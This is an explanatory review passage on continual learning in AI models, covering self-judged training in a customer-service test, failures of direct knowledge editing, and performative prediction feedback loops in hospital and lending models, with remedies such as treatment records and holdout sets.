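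In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, and often thanked it for tasks it had failed. About 80% of the conversations accepted as lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

Learning only from successes verified against true outcomes did not prevent forgetting either. The larger model's overall success rate in the same test fell from 23% to 13%. Most lessons came from airline requests, where its success rate rose from 28% to 35%. On telecom requests, which it never practised, the rate fell from 32% to 10%. The nightly replay contained no telecom examples that could have protected this skill. There were only three runs of each kind, but the telecom score also fell in all three runs of the smaller model.

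The shopping skill was simple, since the model learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. Unlike the runs with true outcomes, the self-judging models also learned from second attempts at failed tasks, so bad lessons may not explain the whole gap. The study is good evidence that small models get worse when they judge their own work, but weaker evidence about larger models, which may judge themselves better.

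### Editing one fact directly

Knowledge editing tries to fix a single error without ordinary training. The common approach has three steps.

1. Find the word and the layer where changing the model's internal signal has the most effect on the answer. The word is often the last part of the subject's name.
2. Calculate the signal m that would make the model give the new answer.
3. Change that layer's weight matrix W so that the word's incoming signal k produces m.

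If an editor ignores the extra term that most methods include to protect other facts, the smallest change that does this is

ΔW = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying ΔW by k gives m − Wk, the difference between the desired output and the current one. For another input k′, the output changes by this difference times kᵀk′/(kᵀk). If k′ has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it, its output changes by 10% as much. One edit may do little harm, but each further edit adds its own side effects.

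In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such edits change what a model knows or only its response to a name. In their example, an edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but also gives "English" after "is not". All nine editing methods failed this negation test on all four datasets. Editing a model with the statement that her language is *not* English also made it answer "English".

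This failure is unsurprising because these language models process text from left to right, so the signal at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Later layers would have to reverse the effect of the edit, and the calculation does nothing to prepare them for that. Liu and colleagues also asked the models whether the new statement was true or false. That question has one right answer, whereas many languages could correctly follow "is not". All the methods scored much lower on it than on the usual test, which checks only whether the model produces the new answer.

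Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, explain why edits might also damage unrelated abilities. A model's internal signals vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the variation in the strongest direction was about 100 million times that in the weakest. Ren and colleagues compare the size of an edit's effect with the normal variation:

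relative change = shift caused by the edit / typical size of the signal in that direction

A shift of 0.01 is negligible where signals typically measure 50, but it is ten times the normal size where they measure 0.001. After 1,000 successive edits, the largest relative changes were in the directions where signals are weak. Ren and colleagues claim only that these directions are fragile, and the result does not prove that they matter for the model's answers.

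Their experiments, which varied the complexity of the knowledge and the number of edits, give more direct evidence of harm. Methods that changed the weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple retrieval system, which stores new facts as text and gives the relevant ones to an unchanged model, did better than every weight-editing method in every condition.

Edits may also leave the old knowledge in place. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Holmov and colleagues in which switching off less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits made with two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT. An operator who needs to remove dangerous or private information therefore cannot assume that an edit has deleted it.

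### How close continual learning is to being solved

The case for optimism about keeping earlier skills is strongest for models with a fixed job. At Bosch, continual learning worked on real data over five years, and the robot system CLARE learned ten tasks in sequence while losing only about two points on earlier ones. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* calls its method for updating a forecaster "cheap, auditable, and effective", although this rests on a single cycle of repair. Better training data alone also raised fact retention from 1% to 46%, which suggests that some of the forgetting comes from poor training data and not from a basic limit of neural networks.

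Sceptics have good evidence that general-purpose language models struggle to learn corrections without losing earlier skills. O'Neill and colleagues describe continual learning as "a long-standing capability gap" between these models and humans. Even with their best method, the model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts after only 20 updates, and its general skills declined. Liu and colleagues think editing is inherently weak because a precise change to one association leaves out the rest of a fact's meaning. In Kongsilp's study, models without reliable outcomes lost most of their gains within weeks.

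Much of the disagreement depends on whether memory outside the weights counts as learning. A retrieval system or an adapter can be enough for an operator who wants to stop a known error from recurring, and retrieval already beats weight editing on the available tests. But a stored fact helps only when a program finds it and supplies it at the right moment. A person who learns that a metal melts in the cold would probably remember this while designing a container, even if nobody mentioned the metal. As of late 2026, these experiments mostly suggest that models can't gain that sort of knowledge from a long series of weight updates.

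The language models in these experiments had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models are thought to have. A larger model might have more room for new knowledge, or more existing knowledge to damage. The tests were also short. Twenty facts is a small fraction of what a deployed assistant would need to learn in a year, and only one year-long run kept its gains. That run had perfect feedback and trained one simple skill.

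## When predictions change the data used for updating

Most of the repairs described so far treat recorded outcomes as the answers the model should have given. This works for the weather, which a forecast cannot change. But people often act on a prediction to prevent the predicted event. If the grid company forecast a record peak and asked customers to save power, demand would fall and an accurate forecast would look too high. Google's changes to its search engine may have had a related effect on Flu Trends, since they altered the searches that the model counted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "performative" for predictions that influence the outcomes being predicted.

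### A correct warning that looks like an error

A hospital model correctly predicts that patients of a certain type have a 40% risk of a dangerous complication without treatment. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and treatment halves the risk. Among 1,000 such patients, 200 have the complication instead of 400. The records show a 20% rate where the model predicted 40%, which looks like a systematic failure.

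If the engineers retrain the model on these records, it predicts a complication rate of 20%. The alert stops appearing, doctors stop treating these patients, and the rate returns to 40%, an increase of 200 complications per 1,000 patients. The model had appeared to overpredict because its correct warnings led doctors to treat these patients. The next retraining brings the alert back, and the cycle repeats.

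| Model in use | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| After first retraining | 20% | No | 40% |
| After second retraining | 40% | Yes | 20% |

The harmful update would pass an acceptance test on fresh data. While the original model is in use, a prediction of 40% has a Brier score of 0.20 and a prediction of 20% has a score of 0.16, so the retrained model looks better. Running both models side by side doesn't help, because only the one doctors see affects treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) gives a counterexample in which naive updating makes a better model appear worse.

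### When repeated retraining settles

The hospital's model never settles because the doctors use a threshold. Any prediction of 30% or less leaves the rate at 40%, and any higher prediction lowers it to 20%, so no prediction matches the rate it produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps like this are common wherever people use a prediction threshold to choose actions.

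Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model again. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, which is how far their distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The distance is the smallest average amount by which cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome with unchanged inputs, it is the difference between the two event rates.
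- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or its minimum curvature. A high value means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, which is the fastest that its slope can change as the parameters or the data change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the sensitivity, convexity or smoothness condition fails.

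Suppose the doctors stop using a threshold and instead treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk θ. The complication rate is then 0.4 × (1 − θ/2), or 0.4 − 0.2θ, so ε is 0.2. The squared loss (y − θ)² has slope 2(θ − y), so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. Since ε is less than this ratio, retraining converges. Starting from 40%, the next three predictions are 32%, 33.6% and 33.3%, and the distance to the stable value of one third shrinks to a fifth with each retraining.

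The stable point need not be the best one. Once the model's effect on treatment is included, the expected squared loss is 0.4 − θ + 1.4θ², which is lowest at a prediction of 35.7%. Neither the stable point nor this minimum is best for the patients. Doctors who knew the untreated risk would treat 40% of patients, but the stable model leads doctors to treat only 33%. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to aiming for stability in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*.

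The predictions with the lowest loss can be ones that cause harm. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges high interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. In one of their formulas, for example, a group's default rate could be 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted rate exceeds 50%. Retraining would then settle at a prediction of 75%, which is accurate. Predicting 83% would raise the default rate to 77% but give a lower squared loss (0.183 instead of 0.188), because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict.

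### Predictions that come true because people act on them

In the hospital example, acting on the prediction made it look wrong, but acting on a prediction can also make it look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule under which doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model trained on past records gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors therefore stop offering them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the records will not show it.

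Accuracy checks are unlikely to expose this error. If the true chance of survival were 9%, 20 deaths in a row would happen by chance about 15% of the time. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm a group of patients while its predictions separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also shows that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has not changed the data. A later version adds that a decline in the model's ability to separate patients may be a sign of benefit. A hospital therefore can't judge whether a model is helping by its accuracy after deployment alone.

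### Evidence from health care

Most of the numbers on this problem come from simulations that use real patient records. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions and models that predict death or acute kidney injury within five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly does not flag.

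| Simulated situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital introduces both models together | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second and third situations show that a model can damage data that other models depend on. A team that looked only at its own model's alerts would miss the damage. The size of the losses depends on the researchers' assumptions about how care changes after a prediction.

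Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, isolated the false decline in accuracy by keeping the model fixed. They took patients whom a published model had flagged but nobody had treated, marked some as treated, and changed some of their bad outcomes to good ones. The model's AUC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In a second simulation, the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The model's measured sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom it flags) was off by about 40% of its true value, and its precision by about 65%.

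Scotland's national SPARRA score estimates each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and general practitioners can see the scores. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when version 3 was already in use. If doctors had helped the patients whom version 3 flagged avoid admission, those patients' risk factors would look less dangerous in the new training data. Liley and colleagues describe this hazard but did not measure its size.

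Their practical solution is to show doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly worsens calibration and AUC. In the hospital example, this would keep the prediction at 40% and the alert in place. But it would also keep the old score if a patient group's untreated risk had really fallen, so it protects against underestimates without correcting overestimates.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

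Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Suppose it lends only when the predicted default risk is below 10%. If the model predicts 5% for a group whose true risk is 15%, the bank makes the loans, sees the defaults and can correct the model. If the model predicts 15% for a group whose true risk is 5%, the bank refuses them all and the error can last indefinitely. Rahman and Tabassum tested their updating policy on 1.35 million loans that had all been issued, so their test also lacks outcomes for refused applicants.

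The outcomes the bank does observe can also bias a retrained model. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records, but half have secure jobs and a 4% risk of default, and the other half have a 16% risk. Loan officers learn about the jobs in interviews and approve only those with secure jobs. The recorded default rate is 4%, so a retrained model predicts 4% for all 1,000. If the bank then replaced the interviews with the model, it would approve everyone and 10% would default.

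Giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be approved can correct for this selection, but only if some approvals are random. A bank could approve, at random, one in 20 of the applicants it would normally refuse and count each outcome 20 times. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that such weighting is impossible under a strict threshold, because everyone on the same side of it gets the same decision. The random loans also cost money, since some will default.

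### Recording treatments and estimating the untreated risk

The first remedy is to record who saw an alert and what they did about it. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Without such records, a hospital cannot tell a treated patient with a 40% risk from an untreated one with a 20% risk.

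But records alone are not enough to estimate the untreated risk. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, half have a true risk of 60% and half 20%, and doctors treat only the sicker half. If treatment halves the risk, complications occur in 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. A model that used treatment as an ordinary input would estimate that treatment raises the risk by 10 points, and one trained only on untreated patients would estimate a risk of 20% instead of 40%. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that ordinary models commonly estimate the effect of blood-pressure drugs with the wrong sign.

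*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests a related method, prediction conditioning, for training on outcomes that an earlier model influenced. The method gives some insight into how predictions affect outcomes, but the results depend heavily on the decision rule. If every patient with the same record got the same prediction and the same treatment, the data contain no similar patients who were treated differently to compare.

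A second remedy is to estimate the risk without treatment from a separate estimate of the treatment's effect, ideally from a randomised trial. If a trial shows that treatment halves the risk, a recorded rate of 20% implies an untreated risk of 40%. This result is accurate only if the assumed effect is accurate. If the analysts wrongly believed that treatment cut the risk by a quarter, they would estimate 27%, and the alert would still disappear.

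Ansari and colleagues use the same logic to correct a model's measured precision:

true precision = recorded event rate among flagged patients + (share of all patients whose event treatment prevented) / (share of all patients flagged)

If a model flags 25% of patients with an observed precision of 20%, and treatment prevents an event in 5% of all patients, the true precision is 20% + 5%/25%, or 40%. In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. This correction assumes that the model changes care only through its alerts, and that analysts have accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome. They cannot fully check the second assumption from the data.

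Repeat visits can also cause a model to count a treatment's benefit twice. Sperrin and colleagues give the example of a patient whose systolic blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 on a drug. If the model includes both the drug and the new reading, each lowers the patient's predicted risk. They propose keeping the untreated reading of 140 and applying the drug's effect separately. They extended this approach to several treatments and tested the resulting models on the records of 4 million British patients. One version had an average calibration error of 0.5 percentage points. Combining an ordinary predictive model with a separate model of the treatments reduced the error to 0.1 points. These methods require analysts to know how each treatment works, which is often uncertain.

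### Withholding the score from some patients

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's score from a random group of patients and update the model on their outcomes. Doctors still examine and treat these patients as they would without the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this group a holdout set.

In the hospital example, if doctors would not treat these patients without an alert, withholding the score from 100 of them would lead to about 20 extra complications. It would also estimate the 40% risk with a standard error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to show that the alert should stay. Retraining on the other patients' records instead would lead to 200 extra complications among the next 1,000 such patients.

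A holdout set also separates the model's effect from drift. If the complication rate stays at 40% in the holdout set and falls to 20% among the other patients, the alerts caused the fall. If it falls to 24% in the holdout set and 12% among the other patients, the underlying risk has changed and the model needs an update.

The size of the group without scores is a compromise, because a small group produces a poor model for everyone else and a large one leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was 10,271, or about 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases among the women without a score, out of about 8,200 cases in total.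 They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more patients.

The ethical objection to holdout sets is that doctors would knowingly give some patients less information than others. Ansari and colleagues argue that this becomes harder to defend once the score is part of standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set, everyone receives worse predictions as conditions change. They accept that their argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, and consider holdout sets easier to justify for milder illnesses. Doctors might also learn from the scores they see and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the model would reduce this problem.

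Fewer patients need to go without help if analysts also use data from those who received it. Chen and colleagues tested whether a newer model predicted readmission better than a hospital's existing score, using a trial of 1,518 discharged patients in which a random group received phone check-ins meant to prevent readmission. Using only the patients who got no calls, they needed a trial of more than 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Including the patients who got calls, weighted to resemble those who didn't, reduced the number to 200, but the weights depend on good estimates of each patient's risk and of the effect of the calls.

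When withholding scores is unacceptable, a hospital can compare patients just above and just below the treatment threshold. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike except for treatment, so a sharp difference in their outcomes is probably due to treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models and thresholds that change over time. However, the comparison measures the effect of treatment only near 30%, and patients at 40% may respond differently.
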